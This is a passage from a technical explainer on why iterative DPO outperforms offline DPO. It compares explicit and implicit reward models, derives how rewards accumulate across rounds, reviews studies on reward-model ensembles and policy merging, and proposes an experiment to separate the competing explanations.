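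2. **Work out the best policy for that reward.** Under the KL penalty this is the reference model multiplied by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$. Substituting the reward from step 1 gives $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} = \pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}$.
3. **Optimise towards it.** Maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the KL divergence between the policy and this target. The network can express the target, because DPO has already produced it, so the divergence falls to zero and reinforcement learning ends at the DPO policy.

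The result holds for any number of pairs and any coverage. In the three-answer example, a reward model that greatly overrated C would lead to the bad policy Q, just as DPO can. Both methods have the same set of best solutions, but the theorem doesn't determine which of those solutions gradient descent will find.

So a gap can appear only if at least one of these things happens:

- The explicit reward model and the policy cannot express the same reward functions, for instance because one network is smaller.
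- Training stops short of the optimum.
- The policy network cannot express the policy that the fitted reward calls for.
- Many solutions fit the labels about equally well, and the two routes tend towards different ones.

### The same labels and the same loss

Swamy and colleagues then tested the two routes under conditions close to those of the theorem. They used about 93,000 human-labelled pairs to train Pythia models, a family of open language models, to summarise Reddit posts. The offline DPO policy and the explicit reward model started from the same SFT model and learned from the same pairs. The only difference was that the reward model had one extra linear layer.

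In the online arm, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst. The policy that wrote the summaries was the reference model. They sampled all the summaries in a single batch, so this amounts to one round of iterative DPO. Both arms used the DPO loss with the same hyperparameters. GPT-4o compared the results with human-written summaries on 600 prompts, and the win rates below are averages over three training runs.

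| Training | Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes over the pairs | 52.2% | not reported |
| One online round from the SFT model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Offline DPO, then one online round | 59.3% | 59.4% |

One online round beat offline DPO by about 6 points at both model sizes, with the same starting point and number of training steps, so extra training doesn't explain the gap. In the smaller model, a second pass over the human pairs added 2.5 points to offline DPO, while a round on newly labelled pairs added 9.6. But in the larger model, training on the human pairs before the online round didn't help.

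Swamy and colleagues also scored policies without a judge, in case the models had merely learned to produce outputs that GPT-4o favors. This score combined how well a policy fit the human labels with how far it had moved from the reference model. An online round still improved the DPO policy's score.

The arms also differ in how noisy their labels are. A reward model ranks summaries by a single consistent standard, and the online pairs contain only the summaries it ranks highest and lowest. The human pairs include close calls and disagreements between raters. Some of the 6 points may come from the cleaner signal in the online pairs.

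### The rival explanations

Swamy and colleagues considered five other explanations for the gap, starting with the idea that fresh answers are valuable in themselves. They rejected this without an experiment, arguing that the new labels add no information and that one could in principle compute the best policy for a given reward without sampling. But fresh answers could still make the existing information easier to use, as supporters of on-policy data claim.

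Another possible explanation is that offline DPO fails to keep the policy near the reference model. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes but doubt that it explains the whole gap. Adding a KL penalty on fresh samples, as Song and colleagues did, still leaves DPO behind fully online methods, and some successful variants of DPO have no reference model. They also point out that both arms of the Pythia experiment used the same penalty. That last point is weaker than it looks because DPO's penalty acts only on the answers in the pairs, so the same formula restrains the policy more effectively when the pairs contain answers it currently writes.

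When Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts in the online round, the win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% in the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% in the larger one. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that redundant samples make the optimisation easier, much as extra filled-in squares make a Sudoku easier even when the original ones already determine the solution. If that were the explanation, more redundant samples should help more.

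The human pairs contained summaries from many different systems, so they next asked whether explicit reward models simply make better use of varied data. They built a narrower dataset in which the SFT model wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the winners. On this dataset, offline DPO reached 56.8%, an online round from the SFT model reached 58.8%, and an online round after offline DPO reached 65.2%. Online training still scored higher, so they reject this explanation too.

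Those three figures also give some support to the on-policy account. The gain over offline DPO was 2 points when the reward model ranked more samples from the SFT model, which had written the original pairs, and 8.4 points when it ranked samples from the DPO policy. The same reward model labeled both sets, so using the improved policy's answers may have helped. But the better run also had an extra stage of training, which could also explain part of the difference, and this experiment had no two-pass control.

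Finally, explicit reward models may generalise better to unfamiliar answers, and the evidence supported this. At 1.4 billion parameters, the explicit reward model scored 0.593 on a likelihood measure over held-out human pairs, against 0.526 for DPO's implicit reward. Removing the reference model from the implicit reward raised its score to 0.567. The ranking was the same for larger models, and for the quality of the summaries when each reward was used to pick the best of 25. But Swamy and colleagues think this leaves the puzzle unsolved, because the explicit reward model was already better on familiar kinds of answers, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that.

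### Why judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues base their own answer on a common observation in computer science, that checking a solution is often easier than finding one. They give the example of a maze. Judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas walking the maze requires knowing which way to turn at every point. A modest number of comparisons between complete routes can teach a model how to judge a route long before the comparisons have covered every turn.

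Text has the same structure because a policy writes one token at a time, and its choice of token has to reflect everything that might follow. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability of token $a$, after the text $s$, by a factor proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, where

$$Q(s,a) = \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[e^{r(y)}\big]$$

The average is over all the ways the reference model might continue. Suppose a news summary earns 2 points if it gives the result of a vote, and 0 otherwise. After one opening word the reference model gives the result half the time, and after another only a tenth of the time. Then $Q$ is 1.43 for the first opening and 0.49 for the second, so the best policy has to boost the first 2.6 times as much as the second. The rule for awarding points doesn't depend on the opening word. An explicit reward model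 has to learn only that rule, while DPO has to learn the right adjustment at every position from comparisons of whole answers.

A reward model as large as the policy can represent just as many functions, so Swamy and colleagues add the assumption that large neural networks tend to find simple functions first and need fewer examples to learn them. Fitting a reward model then amounts to choosing from a small set of simple rewards, $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{sim}}$. Optimising against the chosen reward yields a policy from $\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{sim}})$, the set of policies that are optimal for some simple reward. Offline DPO searches the full set of policies $\Pi$, including many that are optimal only for complicated and implausible rewards.

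They prove that DPO restricted to $\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{sim}})$ would match two-stage training, provided the network can express every policy in that set. They know of no practical way to impose the restriction except by fitting a reward model first. On this view, the bias toward simple rules helps the reward model accurately score answers that nobody compared, and DPO makes less use of that bias.

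### Removing the advantage of judging

If the explanation is right, the rule for judging a summary should be simple enough for a small network to learn. Swamy and colleagues had reward models of different sizes pick the best of up to 25 summaries. For a policy with 6.9 billion parameters, a reward model with 1.4 billion did almost as well as one with 6.9 billion. Giving the smallest policy a larger reward model brought no clear improvement. Larger policies, however, wrote better summaries.

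As a more demanding test, Swamy and colleagues tried two ways of making judging as hard as writing to see whether the gap would disappear.

They first shortened the task to two-word summaries, which require almost no planning. GPT-4o wrote and labelled the training pairs. Offline DPO reached a win rate of 21.9%, and an online round raised it to 23.2%. This gain was 1.3 points, compared with 9.6 for full summaries.

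They then kept the normal length and changed the reward to ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference summary that the model doesn't see. A perfect judge would need to store the reference for every post, and anyone who had those references could copy them out. Offline DPO scored 0.354, an additional online round 0.352, and a second offline pass 0.358.

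Both results match the prediction, but they have other possible causes. When answers are only two words long, the policy can't drift very far from the data, so the on-policy account also predicts a small gap. A reward model also can't predict overlap with a hidden text very accurately, so its labels would be poor, and training on them shouldn't help under any theory.

The hypothesis also implies that the gap should vanish with unlimited labels, since enough comparisons would settle the right choice at every position. When Swamy and colleagues varied the dataset's size, the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points, larger than the 6 points in their main comparison. They conclude that even the full dataset is far too small for the gap to close. That is possible, but if a constant gap can be explained this way, the experiment could not have refuted their hypothesis.

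### When a network cannot express the right answer

The theorem assumes matching networks, but real ones often don't match. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) study what they call misspecification, where the reward model can't express the true reward or the policy network can't express the best policy. To isolate its effect, they assume unlimited labels and perfect optimisation, and measure success by true reward minus the KL penalty.

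| Reward model can express the true reward | Policy network can express the best policy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the best policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better; online DPO does not always close the gap |
| No | Yes | DPO does at least as well as RLHF and sometimes better |
| No | No, and both networks express the same rewards | RLHF and DPO tie; online DPO can beat both |
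| No | No, and one network is more expressive | Either RLHF or DPO can win |

Swamy and colleagues' argument is closest to the case where the reward model is good and the policy network is limited. RLHF then uses the true reward to find the best policy that the network can express. DPO looks for the policy whose implicit reward best fits comparisons between the reference model's answers, and that policy may not earn the highest reward. When the reward model is the weak part, a developer does better to skip it, because a crude reward model discards some of the information in the labels.

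The entries for online DPO are less relevant to why repeated rounds help. In this analysis, true preferences label every new pair, so online DPO receives new outside information. Its advantage over RLHF when both networks fall short therefore shows what developers might gain from new human labels rather than what they can still learn from old ones.

Shi and colleagues also give an example in which both networks can express the right answer and DPO still needs more data. Answers have two tokens. The reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of its $d$ features, while the second token has a simple reward of its own. With $n$ comparisons, an estimator that looks for rules with few features can bring the reward model's error down to the order of

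$$\sqrt{\frac{k \log d}{n}}$$

while the error of the DPO policy is at least of the order of $d/n$. With 10 relevant features out of 10,000 and 10,000 comparisons, that is about 0.1 against 1, ignoring constants. The reason is the same as in the example of the vote. The policy's score for the first token has to include an average over possible second tokens, and this average can involve all the features.

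The example makes the idea of a simpler rule precise, but Shi and colleagues chose it to produce a separation, and developers don't normally train reward models with this kind of estimator. In a small experiment with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model and 1,000 to 9,000 safety comparisons, the explicit reward model did outperform the implicit one when comparisons were scarce.

### How accurately the two kinds of reward judge

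Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) measured the difference more broadly in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, each on one of three preference datasets, once as an explicit reward model and once with DPO. They tested both versions on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on five other datasets.

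On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit reward model was more accurate than the implicit reward in 52% of the experiments, which is effectively a tie. On the other datasets, it was more accurate over 90% of the time. Across five settings with shifted data, the implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst.

Those datasets differ in both prompts and answers, so Lin and colleagues also tested each change separately. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change the answers, they kept the prompts and generated new answers with two versions of LLaMA-3-8B, one of them trained with iterative DPO. The explicit reward model was more accurate in both tests. The second test resembles repeated rounds of training, where the labeller judges a changed policy's answers to familiar prompts.

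They then used each reward as the labeller in two rounds of iterative DPO on Gemma-2B. Both rewards had learned from the same preference pairs. The figures are length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

| Labeller | Before preference training | After offline DPO | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| DPO's implicit reward | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

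In both runs, the policy wrote new answers to the same new prompts. It gained 1.0 point over offline DPO when the implicit reward labelled the answers, and 3.8 points when the explicit reward model did. On these figures, most of the benefit depended on having a separate labeller. However, the results come from one small model on one benchmark. Labeller accuracy is also an imperfect guide in general, since at least one controlled comparison found that accuracy at ranking pairs did not predict the quality of a policy's answers.

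### Simple rules or surface tokens

An explicit reward model may be the better judge for a reason that has nothing to do with the difficulty of writing. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the difference to how each reward is computed. An explicit reward model reads the whole answer, turns it into a hidden vector $h$, and applies a linear layer. If only that layer is trained, a step on the pair $(y_w, y_l)$ changes the reward of some other answer $\bar y$ in proportion to

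$$\langle h_{\bar y},\; h_{y_w} - h_{y_l} \rangle$$

Hidden vectors largely reflect meaning, so raising the winner's score also raises the score of an answer that means much the same, even if the two share no words.

The implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. Suppose the training pairs label "Yes" as better than "No", and we test whether the implicit reward ranks "Sure" above "Never". If the hidden vectors stay fixed, a DPO step on these one-word answers changes only the output vectors for "Yes" and "No". The raw scores of "Sure" and "Never" don't change, and the change in normalisation affects both equally, so their implicit rewards stay equal however long training continues. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token answers with fixed hidden vectors, the implicit reward's accuracy on unseen tokens stays at exactly 50%, while an explicit reward model can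 rank those tokens correctly if the hidden vectors separate good answers from bad ones.

On longer answers, implicit reward models can do worse than chance. Words that could fill the same place in a sentence compete for probability, so making the winning answer more probable can make a paraphrase of it less probable. Razin and colleagues showed this with prompts that asked a model whether it agreed with a statement. They wrote four answers that agreed and four that disagreed, and trained four small models to prefer agreement. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original answers perfectly, but on paraphrases the explicit ones were still 100% accurate and the implicit ones only about 2%. The researchers trained all the parameters, so the effect doesn't depend on fixed hidden vectors.

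A more realistic test used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on general chat data. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test answers or translated them into French and Spanish. Explicit reward models were generally more accurate than implicit ones on both these altered answers and ordinary held-out answers. On mathematics and code, which were new subjects, implicit rewards did about as well or better.

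Razin and colleagues present these findings as an alternative to the idea that an implicit reward ranks answers poorly because the same network must also learn to write them. They prove that the network can learn to rank answers without learning to write them. An implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ even if the policy's chance of producing a correct answer has grown by no more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. If the starting model produces a correct answer once in $10^{20}$ attempts, a policy whose implicit reward ranks answers perfectly may still produce one only about twice in $10^{16}$ attempts.

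They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. In a test starting from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones on new networks 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward model. The language model that supplied the implicit reward produced no correct routes when asked to generate them.

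This contradicts part of what Swamy and colleagues propose. They argue that implicit rewards fit held-out pairs less well because they have to learn something as complex as a generator, but the implicit reward in this task clearly didn't have to. The results on mathematics and code also count against this explanation, because the explicit reward model had no clear advantage there even though judging should be much easier than writing. But their main claim is that, with limited labels, optimising against a simple reward leads to a better policy than fitting the policy directly. The Hamiltonian test compared the models as judges, and the policy never wrote a correct answer, so the test doesn't support training policies directly.

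The two explanations could predict different results for very short answers. Swamy and colleagues expect almost no gap there, since a one-token policy is as easy to learn as its reward. The theorem about unseen tokens applies to this case and allows a large gap in accuracy. The two-word experiment, with its gain of 1.3 points, seems to fit Swamy and colleagues' explanation better, but a large set of training posts probably left few test words unseen. The ROUGE-L result doesn't help decide between the explanations, because that reward counts exact words and attention to surface tokens would be no handicap.

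For a developer running repeated rounds, the two explanations mostly lead to the same advice. Between rounds the policy tends to express familiar content in new words, and explicit reward models handle that kind of change better. But the surface-token explanation suggests that a separate network isn't essential. Razin and colleagues report similar results for a reward model that is asked whether an answer is good, "Yes" or "No", and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score.

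### What should happen if the reward model is the source of the gain

The gains from repeated rounds should shrink where judging an answer is as hard as writing one, and grow on tasks that need long-range planning, such as extended conversations or multi-step work. Swamy and colleagues made the second prediction but did not test it. The choice of labeller should also matter more than how recently the policy generated the answers, so a policy that ranks its own samples by implicit reward should gain much less than one that uses an explicit reward model to rank them.

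Developers should be able to get some of the gain without resampling from the improved policy. They could have the reward model label existing answers, or train the policy offline to reproduce the reward model's scores. The online round that began from the SFT model comes close to testing this, because the SFT model wrote all the answers. That round gained about 6 points over offline DPO with the varied human pairs, and 2 points when the SFT model had also written the original pairs.

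The explanation accounts less well for why a second or third round should help. A fixed reward model learns nothing more from the labels once the first round begins. Later rounds can only teach the policy what it has not yet learned from the reward model, so their gains should shrink quickly. In the Gemma-2B experiment with the explicit reward model, the first round added 3.5 points and the second added 0.3.

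## The case that repeated rounds average out errors

The third explanation is that repeated rounds average out errors. Each round fits the policy to a new batch of judgments and gets some things wrong. If the mistakes differ from round to round, they partly cancel, while changes common to the rounds accumulate. The final policy would then be better than a single round could make it, just as the average of several measurements is usually more accurate than one.

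No published paper seems to make this argument for iterative DPO. The new derivation below draws on DPO's exact solution, a similar result from reinforcement learning, and research on ensembles, which are groups of reward models whose scores a developer combines.

### What several rounds add up to

Suppose each round reaches its exact optimum, and the resulting policy becomes the reference model for the next round. Call the starting model $\pi_0$, and let $r_t$ be the reward implied by the labels in round $t$. DPO's solution multiplies the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$, so the first two rounds give

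$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\, e^{r_1/\beta}, \qquad \pi_2 \propto \pi_1\, e^{r_2/\beta} = \pi_0\, e^{(r_1 + r_2)/\beta}$$

The exponents add. After $T$ rounds, with $\bar r$ for the mean of the $T$ rewards,

$$\pi_T \propto \pi_0 \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big) = \pi_0 \exp\!\Big(\frac{\bar r}{\beta/T}\Big)$$

A single round with reward $\bar r$ and KL penalty $\beta/T$ would produce the same policy. Repeated rounds therefore both average the rewards and weaken the penalty.

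If every round uses the same reward, there is nothing to average, and extra rounds only weaken the penalty. Three rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ then amount to one round at $\beta = 0.033$. Kim and colleagues' convergence formula has this property too. Lin and colleagues also kept the rewards fixed in their Gemma-2B experiment, fitting each one before the first round and reusing it in the second. With exact optimisation, their two rounds would have equalled one round with $\beta$ halved.

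The result depends on resetting the reference model. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) runs iterative DPO both with the latest policy as the reference model and with the initial model kept as the reference. If the reference model never changes, each round starts again from $\pi_0$, and earlier rounds matter only by affecting which answers the policy samples. Some developers keep the original reference model but train on all the pairs collected so far. DPO then fits the average win rate across the batches, which is close to the win rate under $\bar r$ when the reward differences are small and the batches cover the same answers.

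| Reference model | Pairs used in the last round | Final policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reset every round | Latest batch | $\pi_0\, e^{T\bar r/\beta}$ |
| Never reset | Latest batch | $\pi_0\, e^{r_T/\beta}$ |
| Never reset | All batches | Roughly $\pi_0\, e^{\bar r/\beta}$ |

The last arrangement averages the rewards without weakening the penalty, so it could help separate the two effects.

The algebra also assumes that the labels show how much better one answer is than another. They do if a labeller picks the winner at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, but many implementations always mark the higher-scoring answer as the winner. The iterative DPO baseline in *REBEL* (2024) does this, with a fixed reward and a reference model reset every round. An answer that always wins has an unlimited implied reward, so exact optimisation would put all the probability on the top-scoring answer after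 one round. In practice training stops long before that, and the learning rate and number of steps matter as much as $\beta$. *REBEL*'s own method fits the policy to differences in reward, which matches the algebra better.

When labels record only which response won, rounds with different labellers work more like a vote than an average. Voting still reduces errors, but less than averaging would. If three independent labellers each misorder a pair 16% of the time, their majority vote is wrong about 7% of the time. Averaging their scores would lower the error rate to about 4%, if the errors are normally distributed.

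### How much averaging can help

Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 1 point, and a reward signal measures this gap with a normally distributed error of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The signal ranks B above A whenever the error is below −1, which happens about 16% of the time. Averaging four such signals with independent errors reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.5, so the average ranks B above A only about 2% of the time.

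Reward models trained on related data tend to make related mistakes. If each error has variance $\sigma^2$ and every two errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the mean error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{T}\right)$$

Adding more signals shrinks the second term but doesn't change the first. With four signals and a correlation of 0.8, the variance is 0.85 and the mean still misorders the pair about 14% of the time. An unlimited number of signals would only reduce this to 13%.

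Rewards add up over the rounds, so after $T$ rounds the true gap between two answers contributes $T$ times as much to the final log odds as it does after one. Independent errors contribute only about $\sqrt{T}$ times as much, so the true gap gradually outweighs them. But an error common to every round also grows by a factor of $T$, as fast as the true gap. If every labeller overrates a verbose answer by 0.2 points relative to a better one, then at $\beta = 0.1$ this error multiplies the verbose answer's relative odds by about 7 after one round and by about 400 after three.

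### Which errors change between rounds

In the puzzling case, one reward model fitted to the original pairs labels every batch. Its errors are the same in every round, so averaging can't remove them. But DPO also makes errors when it fits the policy to the reward model's judgments, and these can vary from round to round. Each round uses different sampled answers, often different prompts, and a different random order of training examples, so the fitting errors they cause may partly cancel.

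But a single larger round would reduce many of the same errors. If three rounds use 20,000 pairs each, the fair comparison is one round with 60,000 pairs. If a developer compares them with one round of 20,000 instead, any advantage could come from having more pairs labelled by the reward model.

The developer could instead train a different reward model for each round and still use only the original human labels. Splitting the labels into four parts wouldn't gain much. A reward model trained on a quarter of the labels has roughly four times the error variance of one trained on all of them, at least for well-behaved estimators, and averaging four such models only brings the variance back to about that of the single model. Training each reward model on all the labels, with different random seeds or starting networks, can average out the randomness of training. All four would still share any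 errors or gaps in the labels.

### A similar result in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers derived the sum of past rewards in a different way. Many of their algorithms repeatedly estimate how valuable each action is and shift the policy towards valuable actions. In *Leverage the Average*, Kozuno, Pietquin and colleagues (2020) showed that penalising the KL divergence from the previous policy in such an algorithm implicitly averages the value estimates from all the steps so far. Their performance bound averages the estimation errors, whereas in earlier bounds the errors accumulated.

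According to the reviewers' summary that NeurIPS published with the paper, the method is guaranteed to converge when the errors are independent and centred on zero. Standard methods without the penalty don't have this guarantee.

Davey, Shilova and colleagues (2025) point out in *StaQ* that successive errors in real training are correlated, because each new value estimate usually starts from the previous network and learns from overlapping data. To test whether the errors still cancel, the researchers compared the latest error with a weighted average of recent ones over 50 runs, using two simple control tasks, Pendulum and MountainCar, for which a computer can calculate the exact values. As training went on, the average became smaller than the latest error.

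They also tested averaging on five small arcade-style games, using a policy built from the last $M$ value estimates. Performance rose almost steadily with $M$. A policy that used only the latest estimate sometimes collapsed, whereas one that used the last 300 performed about as well as one that used them all.

These results make the averaging explanation plausible for iterative DPO, but the settings differ in two ways. The value estimates in these experiments came from hundreds of repetitions, while iterative DPO often stops after three rounds. Also, Davey and colleagues stored the old networks and added up their outputs, so the sum was exact, whereas a language model has to learn the new policy by gradient descent in every round. Davey and colleagues cite earlier theory in which such approximate updates introduce their own error even when the value estimates are perfect.

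### What reward-model ensembles achieve

A developer can also average reward models directly, without any rounds, which gives a cleaner test of how far their errors cancel. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) reviews two studies from 2023 that established the main pattern. Coste and colleagues optimised policies against several reward models at once and found that ensembles could greatly reduce over-optimisation, particularly when the labels were noisy. The most successful ensembles were conservative, either penalising answers that the members disagreed on or using the lowest score any member gave. According to Wolf and colleagues, the improvements in that study were limited, so they tried optimising the lowest score as well as the mean. The sum over rounds corresponds to the mean, so it neither penalises disagreement nor uses the lowest score, as the conservative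 ensembles did.

In the second study, Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models that give similar scores to familiar answers can give very different scores once optimisation has changed the policy. Ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pre-training runs than when they shared a pre-trained network and differed only in fine-tuning. Even in the more varied ensembles, all members shared some weaknesses, which optimisation exploited. A developer who retrains a reward model from the same pre-trained network in each round gets the less useful kind of variety, which comes from fine-tuning alone.

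Afrin and Shihab analyse why shared errors are hard to detect. They split each reward model's error into a shared part $c$ and an individual part $u$. With $J$ reward models whose parts are all independent of one another,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean error}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{average disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

Measuring how much reward models disagree doesn't reveal the errors they share. Five reward models can give an answer the same score and all be wrong. The researchers prove that no analysis of the scores alone can detect such an error, because the scores would be the same if the answer really were that good. Detecting the error requires an outside check, such as human judgment or a program that verifies the answer.

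They then measured the errors of four reward models from three model families, using answers written by two small language models. Averaging the four reduced the error variance only about as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones would. By the formula above, this implies a correlation of roughly 0.55 between their errors. In the example with a true gap of 1 point, the average of four such signals would misorder the pair about 11% of the time, compared with 16% for one signal and 2% for four independent ones.

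The true correlation may be lower because a held-out reward model stood in for true quality, and any error in that model looks like an error shared by all four members. Afrin and Shihab prove this and propose a correction that uses two independent standards, but they confirmed its effectiveness only on simulated data.

They avoided this problem in another test by using grade-school mathematics questions, which have checkable answers. Five reward models scored up to 32 attempts at each question. The average of their scores picked a correct attempt 10% of the time, 2.8 percentage points more often than the reward models did individually (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average. The model that wrote the attempts solved only 3% of the questions at the first try, so the size of the gain may not carry over to stronger models.

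The same study includes a small trial of iterative DPO. Starting from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the researchers ran three rounds, using the average of several reward models to label the answers. They compared choosing the prompts on which the reward models disagreed most with choosing prompts at random. Over three training runs, choosing by disagreement raised the score from a held-out judge by 0.023 on average, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069. Both versions used the ensemble's labels, so the trial can't show whether an ensemble trains a better policy than a single reward model.

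### Merging past policies

In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) argue that repeated rounds accumulate errors. They say that when mistaken labels distort the policy and that policy becomes the next reference model, later rounds inherit and amplify the distortion. To remedy this, they merge the policies from all the rounds so far by taking a weighted average of their parameters, then use the merged model as the next reference.

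They tested this on Llama-3.2-3B, with 12,000 pairs of answers from a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness. The first round used the human labels. In the next two rounds, the latest policy generated new answers and a separate reward model, UltraRM-13B, labelled them. To simulate noise, they swapped the winner and loser in a random share of the pairs in each round. The table shows how often GPT-4.1-nano preferred the trained model's answers to those of the SFT model.

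| Labels flipped | Round 1 (both methods) | Round 2, ordinary reset | Round 3, ordinary reset | Round 2, merged reference | Round 3, merged reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 66.1% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 62.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 57.4% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 51.3% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 48.5% | 46.4% |

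The results with 10% and 30% of labels flipped are a problem for the averaging explanation. Random flips are independent from one round to the next, which should be ideal for averaging. Flips at these rates bring the win rates closer to 50% but leave the better answer ahead, so the rewards should still add up in the right direction. Yet the third round of ordinary iterative DPO made the model about 2 points worse in both cases, compared with a 1.9-point improvement without added noise. The length-adjusted result at 10% noise also fell, from 28.7% to 23.4%.

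These results are still consistent with averaging, because the effective penalty also weakens with each round. By the third round it is $\beta/3$ if the algebra holds, and with a penalty that weak the policy may over-optimise before much of the noise has cancelled. Noise in one round also affects which answers the policy samples in the next, so the errors may be less independent than the flips that caused them.

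Reversed labels explain the losses in the last row more simply than accumulated noise does. When 70% of labels are reversed, an answer that should win 90% of comparisons wins only 34%. The labels then favour worse answers on average, so extra rounds push the policy further in the wrong direction, as the sum of rewards predicts.

Merging clearly helped in the first three rows, but better averaging is an unlikely reason. If averaging the parameters of similar networks roughly averages their log probabilities, then merging all earlier policies with equal weights gives, after three rounds,

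$$\pi_3 \propto \pi_0 \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\frac{r_1}{2} + \frac{r_2}{3} + r_3\Big)\Big)$$

More than half the weight falls on the last round. If the errors are independent, the variance of this weighted mean is $0.40\,\sigma^2$, compared with $0.33\,\sigma^2$ for ordinary resetting, so merging averages the errors slightly less well. But the weights add up to 1.83 instead of 3, which keeps the policy closer to the starting model. On this reasoning, merging helps mainly by limiting optimisation.

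The experiments offer some support for this. With equal weights and 10% noise, the merged version reached 63.7% in round three, about 4 points above ordinary iterative DPO. A variant of DPO that corrects its loss for flipped labels did better, at 65.9%. The version in the table learned its merging weights from preference pairs, so it also had an extra stage of training. Its advantage in round three was 6.9 points without added noise, 8.7 with 10% of labels flipped and 5.7 with 30%. If cancelling noise were the main benefit, the advantage should have been much smaller without added noise.

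### An experiment that could separate averaging from the alternatives

The algebra suggests comparing three ways of training from the same starting model, with the same original human labels:

1. Run $T$ rounds, resetting the reference model each time and using an independently trained reward model as the labeller in each round.
2. Run $T$ rounds in the same way with one reward model throughout.
3. Run one round at $\beta/T$ with one reward model, on answers sampled from the starting model.

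All three runs should use the same total number of pairs. The labels should be sampled from Bradley-Terry probabilities, since always marking the higher-scoring answer as the winner would break the equivalence between $T$ rounds and one round at $\beta/T$. The researchers should repeat the second and third runs with each of the $T$ reward models and average the outcomes, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusually good reward model.

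| Main source of the gain | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Averaging the labellers' errors | $T$ rounds with different labellers beat both other runs |
| Training on current outputs | Both runs with $T$ rounds beat the single round |
| A better-fitting separate reward model | All three tie, and all beat offline DPO at $\beta/T$ |
| A weaker effective KL penalty | All three tie, and all beat a single round at $\beta$ |

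More than one of these could be true, so the size of each difference matters as well as the order. A fourth run would show whether averaging needs repeated rounds. It would use a single round at $\beta/T$, labelled with the mean score of all $T$ reward models. With exact optimisation, it would produce the same policy as the first run. If it did equally well in practice, the developer could get the benefit of averaging from an ensemble without resampling.

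Before training, the researchers should also measure the correlation between the reward models' errors, for example by comparing their scores with those of a gold reward model. If the correlation is about 0.55, using three labellers would reduce the error rate in the 1-point example only from 16% to 12%. The experiment would then need either enough training runs to detect a small difference or reward models built from separately pre-trained networks, whose errors may be less correlated.

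## The case that the gains come from better judges, stronger optimisation and longer answers

The three explanations so far assume that repeated rounds produce a better model. A sceptic can object that most published comparisons change several things besides the number of rounds. The iterated model often learns from a labeller trained on far more preference data than the offline model was. It usually trains for longer and moves further from its starting point. It also tends to write longer answers, and the language models that judge most benchmarks favour longer answers. If these differences explain the whole gap, a developer could match repeated rounds by giving offline DPO more labels and a weaker KL penalty. The part of the gap that comes from length might not be an improvement.

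### What the labeller had already learned

The *RLHF Workflow* recipe shows the problem most clearly. Dong and colleagues trained its reward model on about 850,000 preference pairs from ten public datasets. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had labelled about two thirds of the pairs, and people had labelled the rest. The reward model started from Meta's chat version of LLaMA-3-8B, which Meta had already trained on preferences, whereas the policy started from the base model after ordinary fine-tuning. The offline DPO baseline made one pass over a single dataset, Nectar, which contains answers ranked by GPT-4.

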